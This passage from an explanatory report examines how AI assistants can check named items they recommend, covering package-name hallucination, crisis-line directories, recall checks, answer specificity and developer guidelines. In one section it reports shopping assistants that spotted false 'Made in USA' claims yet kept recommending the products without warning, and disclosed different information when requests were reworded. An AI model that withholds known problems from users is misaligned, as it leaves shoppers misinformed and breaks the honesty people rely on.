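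Whether a mark like that makes people safer depends on how much they checked before. If 28 of 100 such answers are wrong and checking always exposes an error, someone who used to check nothing and now checks only the marked answers would go from accepting 28 wrong answers to accepting 9. But someone who used to check everything and now checks only the marked answers would go from accepting none to accepting 9.

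*SpanUQ* also raises this danger, because a user who sees marks on part of an answer may assume someone has checked the rest. The experimental evidence is mixed. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more. But in the 2024 medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers didn't trust the others more. When an unhedged answer was wrong, their accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate analyses, and the hedges applied to whole answers rather than parts of them.

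### Sound advice with a doubtful name

None of these experiments tests sound general advice that includes one doubtful named item. The second car experiment is closest, because people had to make a consumer choice and the doubt concerned a particular measurement. But the researchers had already chosen the two cars to compare, so nobody was relying on the AI to name a product. In the medical and trivia experiments, the part that could be wrong was a yes-or-no answer.

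It seems safe to assume that people outside these studies also often accept a fluent wrong answer and seldom open the links beside it. An accurate mark on something people can easily check will probably make more of them check it. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, because the AI was often wrong by design and the participants were mostly volunteers with only a small payment at stake. A person whose card a thief is using might check a number more carefully than the participants did, or might be in too much of a hurry to check it.

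Most of these experiments also measure reliance by whether a person's final answer matches the AI's. That won't work for two-part advice, because the best outcome is for people to follow one part and check the other. The victim of the theft should call the bank straight away but get the number from the app. If researchers counted only whether people did everything the assistant suggested, they would record this as a failure to rely on good advice.

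A better experiment would record the two decisions separately and limit how much people can check. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a test in which 18 people had a small number of checks to use on a long AI answer and had to decide which statements most deserved them. A similar test about a stolen card could show whether people use their check on the phone number or waste it on the advice to call the bank.

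Marking the named item as doubtful doesn't help a user whose circumstances make generally sound advice unsafe, because the doubt is about whether the advice suits that person. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer mentioned missing context, but readers would still have to work out which facts about their lives matter. A reader diagnosed with kidney disease can act on a warning next to the name of a salt substitute that says "Don't use this if you have kidney disease".

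## Can an assistant check a particular item before naming it?

If an assistant puts a warning beside a phone number, the user still has to check the number and may be in a hurry. The assistant, or the software around it, could often do the check instead, for example by looking up a package in a registry, taking a crisis line from a maintained directory, consulting recall notices or searching for a bank's own website. Each of these checks catches only some bad items.

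### Names on a public list

Software packages are the easiest items to check, because every valid name is on a public list. Most tools look a name up after the model has written it. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that stops the model from writing an unregistered name.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores every possible next token. When the model begins a command that installs Python packages, PackMonitor starts comparing each possible next token with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI, the Python registry. If adding a token would produce a string that no registered name begins with, PackMonitor sets that token's score to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete registered name.

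The researchers tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 programming requests each. They compared PackMonitor with two other remedies: giving the model some real package names to read first, and asking it to check its own answer. The table shows the share of package names that were invalid.

| Model | No remedy | Real names supplied | Model checks itself | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
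| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the model can't write a name that isn't on the list. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. The other remedies helped surprisingly little. Asking a model to check itself cut the error rate by only 10% to 40%, presumably because a model that invents a package will often make the same mistake when asked about it again.

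Retraining a model on correct examples worked better but made the model worse at programming. In a separate test, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of standard programming problems the model solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that score unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm, because those problems ask for short functions rather than installation commands, so PackMonitor would rarely have intervened.

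The bigger doubt is that the model may replace the invented name with a real package that the user doesn't need. Suppose the list contained only "google-auth", "google-genai" and "protobuf", and the user needed protobuf. A model that had started to write the invented name "google-protobuf" would get as far as "google-" and then have to finish with "auth" or "genai". Liu and colleagues counted invalid names, not unsuitable ones, so their results don't show how often this happens. Unlike most invented names, an unsuitable package installs without an error message.

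### A registered name can still be wrong

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second check for packages that do exist. They gave 300 Python requests to a small Llama model and passed its failures to a larger one. About a third of the requests were meant to cause mistakes. Their software extracted 823 package names and flagged 179 of them. Of those, 89 weren't on PyPI, but the other 90 were, so an existence check alone would have let them through.

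The software flagged those 90 because their registry entries looked suspicious. It relied mainly on how many maintainers a package listed and whether the package linked to its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The paper describes the packages as squats (names taken because they resemble a known project) or low-quality lookalikes.

That description probably overstates the problem. The 90 flags cover 36 different names, and one name, "pil", accounts for 40% of the flags. Programmers install a popular image package as Pillow but load it in code as PIL, so "import PIL" is correct. The software would still flag it because a different package called pil also exists. The names "faiss" and "skimage" have the same problem. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they didn't inspect every flagged package, and that PyPI's public data doesn't show most maintainers, which makes small genuine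 projects look suspicious.

So the study doesn't show how often models name impostors, but it does show why checking that a package exists can't determine which package a name refers to. A developer who sees PIL in some code and installs "pil" will get a real package, but not the one the code needs.

A second model wasn't much help either. The larger Llama fixed only 14 of the 85 failures it received, and the two models often invented the same names.

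*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The researchers tested code from six models and looked at each package's age, number of releases, author and description. Their method raised ten flags that a registry lookup had missed, all for the same two packages and in response to requests about obscure or invented libraries. It gave each of the two about a 30% chance of being bad. The researchers did not judge either to be malicious, and both may be honest new projects.

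A 30% chance is too low to justify calling a package dangerous, but it's high enough to affect a recommendation. If an established package does the same job, the assistant should name that one. If none does, it can tell the developer that the package is new and has little public record.

### A directory that someone maintains

A developer can also limit an assistant to items that someone has vetted. PackMonitor can work from a company's own list of approved packages, and ChatGPT does something similar with crisis lines. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows helplines based on the user's location, in partnership with ThroughLine, which runs an international directory. When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, a small message such as "Help is available" may appear.

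With this arrangement, the number comes from a database, so the model doesn't have to predict the digits. That should prevent most invented and foreign numbers if the system has the right location and the model doesn't add a number of its own. ChatGPT's correct answers in Hart's test are what we would expect from such a directory, though the test couldn't show where they came from.

ThroughLine lists more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries. To be listed, a service must reach at least stage seven of a nine-point scoring system. It must also be free, available without an appointment and staffed by people rather than a chatbot.

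ThroughLine gets the details in its directory from the helplines themselves and regularly reconfirms them. Its staff also test selected phone numbers and links, audit the entries by country and topic, and make daily corrections when helplines report changes. An older page, ThroughLine's *FAQ's*, gives the interval between confirmations as nine months. At that pace, 1,500 services would require about eight confirmations every working day. A closed helpline's number would stay in the directory for four and a half months on average if nothing else revealed the closure.

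ThroughLine claims in *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. The figure is weak evidence, because ThroughLine doesn't name the websites and sells an alternative to them. But a list that nobody maintains will certainly become less accurate as services close and numbers change.

ThroughLine reports that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline, so a directory has none to list for the others. An empty entry is still useful, because the assistant can then suggest something else, such as emergency services or a person the user trusts.

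An assistant can also give a correct number for a service that is wrong for the caller. On its page, OpenAI advises people who have overdosed to call emergency services rather than a crisis line. A directory can list both numbers, but the assistant has to work out from the conversation which one the person needs.

### Recalls, support dates and malware records

A product can be real and correctly named but no longer a good choice, and public records such as recall lists show some of these cases. To use a recall list, an assistant would have to match the exact model, and sometimes the production dates, then read what the notice tells owners to do. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sorts remedies into types that include refunds, repairs, replacement, disposal and new instructions. A cot that owners must throw away is a bad recommendation, but one that needs only new instructions may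 still be a good one if the assistant passes them on.

Checking recall notices might not have ruled out the car seat that ChatGPT suggested to Morgan, because the safety alert came from Which? rather than a regulator. To catch such cases, an assistant also has to check independent test results and decide whose standard to use when the tester and the regulator disagree.

Security-support dates are simpler to check. Once an assistant finds the date a phone's updates end, it only has to compare that date with today's. This check would have ruled out the outdated phone that ChatGPT suggested. Owners may not know the date. In March 2025, Consumer Reports introduced model legislation to prevent "zombie" connected devices and asked readers whether they knew if Amazon still supported their Alexa speaker.

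Deployed assistants do run status checks on software. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the company's own coding agent would check every package it added against GitHub's database of security warnings. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced the same check for other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, when they work in GitHub projects. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026), in July 2026 GitHub also began importing malware records into the database from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

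These checks run automatically, but only after the agent has chosen a package and put it in the code. GitHub (2026) released another tool as a public preview in May. It lets an agent consult the database when the user asks about vulnerable packages, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't think to ask.

A package also gets a malware record only after someone finds the malware. On 23 May 2026, neither of the two packages that Hillah and colleagues flagged had a record in the main public collection. They may have been harmless, or nobody may have examined them, and the lack of a record doesn't show which. Looking up a package also doesn't check the other packages it depends on.

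It is much harder to find evidence that shopping assistants consult recall notices before they recommend something, although the notices are public.

### When a search settles the matter

A search can check items that have no registry or directory. It settles a question when it finds a page published by whoever decides the answer. A bank decides which number its customers should call, and a phone's maker decides when its updates end, so their websites are conclusive on those questions. But a car seat's maker doesn't decide how well the seat protects a child in a crash, so a laboratory's test results are better evidence than the maker's website.

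The assistant also has to know that the page is official. Imitations are also presented as official, so it needs a source outside the search results, such as a regulator's register that lists the bank's web address. Sometimes there is no official page, as with Russell & Bromley after its original business closed. If an assistant can't find an official page, it should be more suspicious of the pages it does find.

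Other websites add evidence only if their authors found the answer independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant thinks a clinic's phone number is as likely to be wrong as right. It finds the number on a page that would be eight times as likely to show it if it were right than if it were wrong. The odds that the number is right become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If three pages show the number and each author rang the clinic to check, the odds are 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1, and the probability is 99.8%. But if two of the authors copied the third, the odds are still 8 to 1.

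An assistant that counts pages will confuse the two cases. It can do better by looking for signs of copying, such as identical wording or the same mistakes, and by giving more weight to one page from the clinic than to any number of pages that list it.

### Information that the assistant doesn't volunteer

A check is useful only if the assistant acts on the result. In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, a Columbia Law School report, Meyer and Harris (2026) investigated two shopping assistants, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They focused on products with "Made in USA" in the title or listing but with the origin given as another country or "imported". American rules reserve the label for products "all or virtually all" made in the country (Retail Gazette, *Amazon and Walmart AI ‘can spot false Made in USA claims’*).

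Both assistants could recognise these conflicts, but they did not warn shoppers about them. The researchers found that the assistants continued to recommend or display the products, according to the broadcaster News 12. A wrong country of origin will hurt few people, but an assistant that behaved the same way with recalls could recommend a dangerous cot even though it had access to the recall notice.

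Small differences in wording also changed what the assistants disclosed. According to Baratta (2026), the researchers asked Alexa for fly-fishing reels made in the USA, and it replied that it didn't have access to that information. When they changed "Made in the USA" to "in USA", it listed American-made reels. It also readily listed products made in China. According to PPC Land, the Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute got the same pattern from Alexa. Sparky declined the institute's request to judge the origin claims of products in a shopping cart, but when the institute reworded the request, Sparky ranked the same products by how believable their claims were.

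Meyer and Harris report that both chatbots described the lack of action as a business decision. That is poor evidence of the companies' motives, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any information about its developer's reasons. Sparky gave the institute a different explanation, that an earlier refusal would have been "overly cautious". Amazon denies that it intentionally withholds information about origin, and says it is working to make Alexa better at providing it. Walmart did not respond to the Journal.

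Fear of legal trouble could also explain the contrast with Chinese goods, since American regulators can seek penalties specifically for false "Made in USA" claims. *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces those rules, to investigate.

Whatever the reason, shoppers had to know about the problem before they could get help with it. A developer could avoid this by having the assistant compare each product's title with its stated origin before recommending it, and leave the product out or mention the conflict if the two disagree. The two-step prompt from In and colleagues, which had models list a user's risks before answering, worked similarly.

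### When an agent installs or buys the item

An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks itself, such as installing packages or placing orders. The user may not see an item's name before the agent acts on it, so a warning beside the name may not help.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* is Eriksen's first-hand account of an invented package that agents had instructions to install. Eriksen, who works on security at the company Aikido, was looking for package names that appeared in code and documentation but that nobody had published. One was react-codeshift, which a language model had apparently made up by combining the names of two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

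Eriksen traced the name to a collection of 47 machine-written "skills" (instruction files for agents) that a programmer put on GitHub on 17 October 2025. About a hundred people had copies of the collection with the file in the same place. One user copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 code repositories (project folders) referred to a package that had never existed.

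Eriksen published an empty package to keep anyone else from taking the name, and no one was harmed. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners and mirrors download new packages. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills' instructions, but the counts don't show who downloaded the package, and some of the downloads may have been by people.

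The case shows how the four kinds of check can fail together. On 13 January, a registry lookup would have shown that react-codeshift didn't exist. Two days later, the same lookup would have found it, although the package still couldn't do anything described in the skills. No vetted directory covered these instructions, and a malware database would not have listed a harmless package. A search would have found 237 repositories that matched, but only because they all derived from one original file. Opening the package would have shown immediately that it was empty.

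Eriksen advises people who write skills to confirm that a package exists and comes from the publisher they expect. But an agent may read the skill months later, when the package has changed or someone else controls it, so the agent needs to check again just before installing.

Many tools ask for permission first, but this protects people only if they have information to judge by. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen gives an example in which the request shows a package's name and version but nothing to indicate whether it is genuine. Eriksen admits that most people, Eriksen included, would just agree. A better request would show who published the package, when, and what the agent would use it for.

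Shopping agents can make similar mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes how Amazon copied the listings of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, and placed orders with her for its customers. Burzio was pleased with the extra sales until people began to complain. An experimental AI tool had written Amazon's listings, and they didn't always match the products.

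A customer on Burzio's own website would have seen her description before paying. An agent could also compare the two descriptions when it places the order and, if they differ, consult the customer. Skipping the check does less harm with stationery than with software, because a customer can usually return a parcel. Once a malicious package has run, removing it doesn't undo any copying of passwords or files.

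## How specific should the assistant's advice be?

When an assistant can't check a name, or a check leaves some doubt, it can give a less specific answer. "Buy from a shop on the manufacturer's list" is more likely to be sound advice than the name of one shop, and "buy from an established shop" may be more likely still. Psychologists call the specificity of an answer its grain size. A less specific answer is more likely to be true but gives the listener less to act on, so an adviser has to decide how much detail to give up for accuracy.

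### How people choose a grain size

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. In three studies, the rankings fitted an additive model of accuracy and informativeness, in which more of one can make up for less of the other. If a village is 21 miles away, someone who weighs the two this way may well prefer the false estimate "between 22 and 25 miles" to the true but much vaguer "between 5 and 100 miles".

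When people give a range that they say is almost certain to contain the right figure, it often doesn't. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but the wish to be useful may also contribute. Yaniv and Foster (1997) suggest judging estimates as part of an exchange between the people who give them and the people who use them. A very wide range is safe but of little use to the listener, so a speaker who is trying to help may give one that is too narrow. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author make a similar argument about guesses. Asked who will win the Republican nomination, a person can say "Trump", which is more informative, or "Trump or DeSantis", which is more likely to be right.

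Preferring detail makes sense for distances, because a slightly wrong estimate is still useful. But a nearly right name or phone number is useless, so an adviser who gives names as freely as estimates will be too specific.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied what happens when people know too little to give an answer that is both safe and useful. Participants could make their answers as broad as they liked, but they often gave more specific answers than their confidence justified, especially when they knew little. Being able to say "don't know" let them avoid choosing between a safe answer and a useful one. An adviser who half remembers a phone number has the same problem, because "it starts with 0800" is safe but useless. The adviser can instead admit not knowing the number and explain where to find it.

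### Models that retreat to a coarser answer

Most factual tests for language models accept an answer at only one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) describes a test that accepts several. If the question is when Barack Obama was born, both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are correct, though the first is more informative. The paper also introduces DRAG, which combines several of a model's responses into one answer whose level of detail depends on how uncertain the model is. When less detailed answers counted as correct, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rarely mentioned people and things. Models evidently contain some correct information about many rare subjects even when they get the details wrong.

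A later method adds a statistical guarantee. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from the observation that hedges are hard to interpret. "I think there is an 80% chance" might describe the model's confidence or how often such answers are right, and readers disagree about what "likely" means. Their method replaces the hedge with a vaguer claim that the model can make with more confidence. It works as follows:

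1. The model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the software counts each group.
3. Starting with the most common answer, the second model adds the groups closest to it in meaning, producing larger and larger sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
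4. For each set, the second model writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none outside it.
5. The researchers take questions with known answers and find how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to reach a chosen level of accuracy. They then apply that threshold to new questions.

Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100 answers. If the most common answer came up 25 times, the method has to widen the claim until it covers at least 60 answers. If the most common answer came up 90 times, the method can leave that answer as it is.

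The last step makes the method "conformal", a term for statistical methods that use past errors to set a limit on future ones. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on questions like those used to set the threshold, so a system could meet its target overall and still be much less reliable on phone numbers for small towns.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a small Llama model on 4,289 real Google queries and on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims. On both sets, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on questions not used to set the threshold. On SimpleQA, accuracy was also close to the lower limit of that range, so the method wasn't making answers much vaguer than it had to.

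The small model's coarser answers were right more often than GPT-4o's usual answers, which score 38.2% on SimpleQA. The comparison favors the small model, because GPT-4o wasn't allowed to be vague and also helped write the small model's answers.

One question was where Pepi Litman, a Yiddish singer, was born. The model's most common answer was Kyiv. The next version was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and the one after that dropped "central or eastern". Litman came from Ternopil, in the west of the country, so only the last version can be right. It may satisfy someone curious about Litman's life, but someone trying to order a birth certificate still doesn't know which city to contact.

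When told only to be less specific, the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whether or not it was sure of them. Training a model on about 3,800 examples from the full method worked better. The trained model did not change the founding date of the United States even when it had to be confident. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it went from a full date of birth to just the year, and then to a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader no useful information.

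These methods suit advice only when a person can still act on the coarser answer. With crisis lines they often can, because the name of a national service is easier to get right than its number, and a caller can look the number up. With products, a partly specific answer can be the least useful kind. CHOICE complained that chatbots sometimes named a brand instead of a model, and one brand can make both a safe cot and an unsafe one. A reader who sees "contact a national helpline" also can't tell whether the assistant left out a number that might be wrong or never looked for one.

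### When is a name worth the risk?

How specific the advice should be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which these methods leave out. Suppose a user asks an assistant where to buy a certain make of walking boots online. Let *b* be the value of being given a shop's name, *q* the chance that the name leads to harm, *r* the chance of the same harm if the user searches alone, and *H* the size of the harm.

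If the assistant names a shop, the user can expect *b* − *qH*. If it doesn't, the user searches alone and can expect −*rH*. Naming is better when *b* − *qH* > −*rH*, or

*b* > (*q* − *r*)*H*

The assistant should name something specific only when the value of doing so exceeds the harm it adds. The user faces some risk either way, so only the added risk counts against the suggestion.

As an invented example, suppose that naming a shop saves the user £2 worth of time. The named shop has a 4% chance of being fake, the user has a 1% chance of picking a fake without help, and a fake costs the user £100. Naming the shop then adds (0.04 − 0.01) × 100, or £3, of expected harm to gain £2, so the assistant should withhold the name, even though 96% of the shops it would name are genuine. Naming is worthwhile here only if *q*, the chance that the named shop is fake, is below 3%.

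A check can reverse that. Suppose the assistant compares the shop with the manufacturer's list of authorised sellers. This lowers *q* to 1.5%, but the wait reduces the value of the name by 50p, to £1.50. The name now adds only (0.015 − 0.01) × 100, or 50p, of expected harm. The checked name is still slightly riskier than the user's own search, but the time saved outweighs the extra risk, so naming the shop is better.

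| Option | Time saved, less the cost of the check | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the name | £0 | £1.00 | −£1.00 |
| Name a shop without checking | £2.00 | £4.00 | −£2.00 |
| Name a shop after checking | £1.50 | £1.50 | £0 |

Some people will object to adding up gains and losses across users. Among 1,000 users, there would be 15 victims with the checked names instead of 10, so five more people would each lose £100 while everyone else saved a little time. That may be acceptable for boots but not for cots, where the harm is a child's death. The formula partly allows for this, because the extra risk that a given benefit can justify shrinks towards zero as *H* grows. When *H* is very large, the assistant should name an item only if it is at least as safe as what the user would have found alone.

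### What the formula leaves out

It assumes that a user who gets no name will calmly look for one. Someone who needs a plumber because water is coming through the ceiling may not. If 5% of people gave up when they got no name, and giving up cost each of them £60 in damage, then on the earlier figures withholding a name would cost an average of £3.95 per user, with £3 from those who give up and 95p from those who search and find a fake. Naming a plumber without checking would still cost £2, so it would be the better choice.

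The formula also treats a loss as equally bad whoever suggested the shop. Many people would hold a company more responsible for its assistant's suggestion than for a shop the user found alone. If harm from the assistant's suggestion counts for more than about 1.67 times as much as the same harm from the user's own search, withholding the name is again the better choice, even after the check. The victim loses the money either way, but a company can more easily prevent losses from its assistant's suggestions, and an assistant that keeps repeating one bad name sends many people to the same fraudster.

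In practice, the assistant won't know *q*, but for a single decision it can use the expected value. If *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the expected harm is the same as if it were certainly 4%, and withholding the name is still better. But an assistant that could tell the 2% names from the 6% names would give only the 2% ones. It would break even on those and lose £1 by withholding the others, so its average loss would be 50p instead of £1. An assistant whose confidence matches its accuracy can therefore help people without knowing any more names.

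The value of *r* is just as uncertain, and withholding a name is safe only if *r* is low. Alex Rivlin got the false cruise line number from an ordinary Google search. When fraudsters have filled the search results for a rare query, a user who searches alone may face the same 4% risk as the assistant, or a higher one. And if shoppers start buying from whatever shop an assistant names, fraudsters profit more from planting fake shops, and *q* rises.

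The formula doesn't help much with an exceptional user, because no check on the shop or product will lower the risk.

### Four replies to one request

Here are four ways to answer the question about boots. The shop and the manufacturer are invented.

- A plain name: "You can buy them from Alder Outdoor."
- A name with a specific doubt: "Alder Outdoor seems to sell them, but I couldn't confirm that it's an authorised shop. Look for it on Fellgate's list of sellers before you pay."
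- A way to choose: "Pick a shop that has traded for several years, pay by credit card, and be suspicious of very large discounts."
- An official source: "Fellgate lists its authorised sellers on its website. Any of those should be fine."

The shop's name alone is the easiest answer to use, and it's fine if the assistant has checked the shop, but the reply would look the same if it hadn't.

The value of the second reply depends on how many people follow the instruction. Using the earlier figures, suppose that looking at the list takes 50p worth of the user's time and always exposes a fake. The reply is then worth £1.50 if everyone looks, but −£2 if nobody does, which is no better than the plain name. It beats withholding the name only if more than about 29% of people look. In the earlier experiment on links and explanations, people opened at least one link 22% to 28% of the time, which would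 be slightly too few. A precise warning just before a payment should get more people to check than a row of links beside a trivia answer, but how many more is unknown.

Advice on how to choose lasts longer, since the user can apply it to the next purchase. It also suits decisions that depend on taste or circumstances, such as how stiff a boot should be. It works badly when the user can't observe what matters. A well-made fake shop can claim to have traded for 20 years, and a parent can't tell how a car seat performs in a crash by examining it in a shop, however carefully.

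Pointing the user to an official source works best when the source's owner decides the answer, as Fellgate decides who its authorised sellers are. If the list saves half the search time and leaves a 0.5% risk, this reply is worth £1 − £0.50, or 50p, which is more than the checked name is worth. But the user still has to reach the real Fellgate website, the list may be out of date, and many good products have no official list. A direct link solves the first problem if the assistant has confirmed the address.

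An assistant can also combine these replies. If it has found Alder Outdoor on the list, it can name the shop and link to the entry, so the user can act on the advice and check it quickly. It should not give an unchecked name without a warning, although that reply is the shortest and probably the most satisfying to read.

### Vague answers and confident names

One argument for more specific advice is that vague advice does harm too. A vague answer leaves the choice to someone who asked because they couldn't make it. This matters most in a crisis, when people may give up rather than look further.

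On the other hand, readers can trust a confidently stated name more than they should, because they tend to assume that someone picked it for a reason. People who learn that the names are unreliable may also start to ignore the good general advice that comes with them.

The first objection is about leaving people with nothing to act on and the second is about hiding where a name came from, so they conflict less than they seem to. In a crisis, an assistant that knows the user's country can usually satisfy both by giving a crisis line from a maintained directory and the emergency number, which is short, rarely changes and appears on thousands of pages. If it has only a number it can't confirm, it could give that and add the line "if this doesn't connect, call emergency services". No experiment described here tested such a reply, but it seems better than silence or a bare number.

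The second objection is stronger for an ordinary purchase. Someone who spends five more minutes looking for boots loses very little, so the assistant should leave the name out more readily.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to have. Claude should be calibrated, which means admitting uncertainty when it is relevant and not sounding more or less confident than it is. It should also avoid being too cautious, for example by adding unnecessary disclaimers or giving "wishy-washy" responses, and should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

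The document condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. That needn't rule out a more general answer when Claude is unsure of a name, because the motive is different. But an assistant that knows a good helpline number and says only "contact a helpline" to avoid blame would come close to epistemic cowardice.

Claude should also avoid creating false impressions, including by "misleading implicature", the kind of unspoken suggestion that Grice studied. This may be the most relevant guidance for naming specific items. If "use a password manager such as X" implies that the adviser has some reason to favour X, then Claude would mislead the user by naming X without such a reason, even if X turned out to be excellent.

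When an action could do harm, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and what difference Claude's help makes. These correspond roughly to *q*, *H* and the gap between *q* and *r*. They also want Claude to consider factors that the formula lacks, such as how vulnerable the people involved are and whether Claude is the direct cause. They suggest imagining the same message from 1,000 different users and choosing the best response to all of them, as in the boots example.

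None of this covers when Claude should name a shop or a phone number. When there is a risk to life, Claude must always refer users to relevant emergency services or give basic safety information, but the rule doesn't mention checking that an emergency number is correct. The sections on helpfulness and honesty set no separate standard for details like these. Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines, for example on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, but doesn't publish all of them, so Claude may have been trained on an unpublished rule about this.

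OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that care includes doing work people can rely on. An August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

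The new version also limits how far a model should decide for the user. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked but shouldn't treat its own prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision. In the boots example, this seems to favour telling the user about the doubt over silently leaving out the shop. This guidance fits less well when the user is in no state to weigh a doubt.

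OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recognises the problem of exceptional users in general terms, noting that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation" and giving this as one reason for explicit rules. It also predicts that trust will increasingly depend on skills such as communicating uncertainty well.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes new guidance on context, people's own choices and social norms, but no rule about named items. Constantin also reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models how to handle hard cases. Whether to give a frightened user an unconfirmed phone number would make a good hard case, because honesty about the doubt conflicts with the user's need for something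 to act on.

### The line in financial advice

Financial regulators have had to decide when naming an investment creates extra duties. In Britain and the European Union, an adviser makes a personal recommendation, roughly, by recommending that a client buy, sell or keep a particular investment and either presenting it as suitable for the client or basing the advice on the client's circumstances. "With your income and plans, you should buy this fund" is a personal recommendation, while "Spread your savings across many companies" is general information. Before making a personal recommendation, a firm normally has to ask about the client's finances, aims and ability to bear losses.

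A newspaper can publish a list of ten funds to buy without making a personal recommendation, because it is addressing the public. The extra duties begin when an adviser recommends a particular investment to a particular person, and matching a specific recommendation to a person is also where an assistant's advice tends to go wrong. An assistant's reply to someone who has just described their debts and health looks more like the adviser's recommendation than the newspaper's list, however a court would classify it.

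OpenAI has used a similar distinction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, summarises an earlier version of the Model Spec that had a rule titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice".

The financial rules rightly require an adviser to ask about the person before naming a product, and an assistant could do the same. But the rules also have a side effect that an assistant should avoid. A firm can escape the extra duties by giving only general information, which leaves customers who can't afford personal advice to pick a fund alone. Some will choose well, but others will buy whatever they saw advertised or leave their savings in cash for decades.
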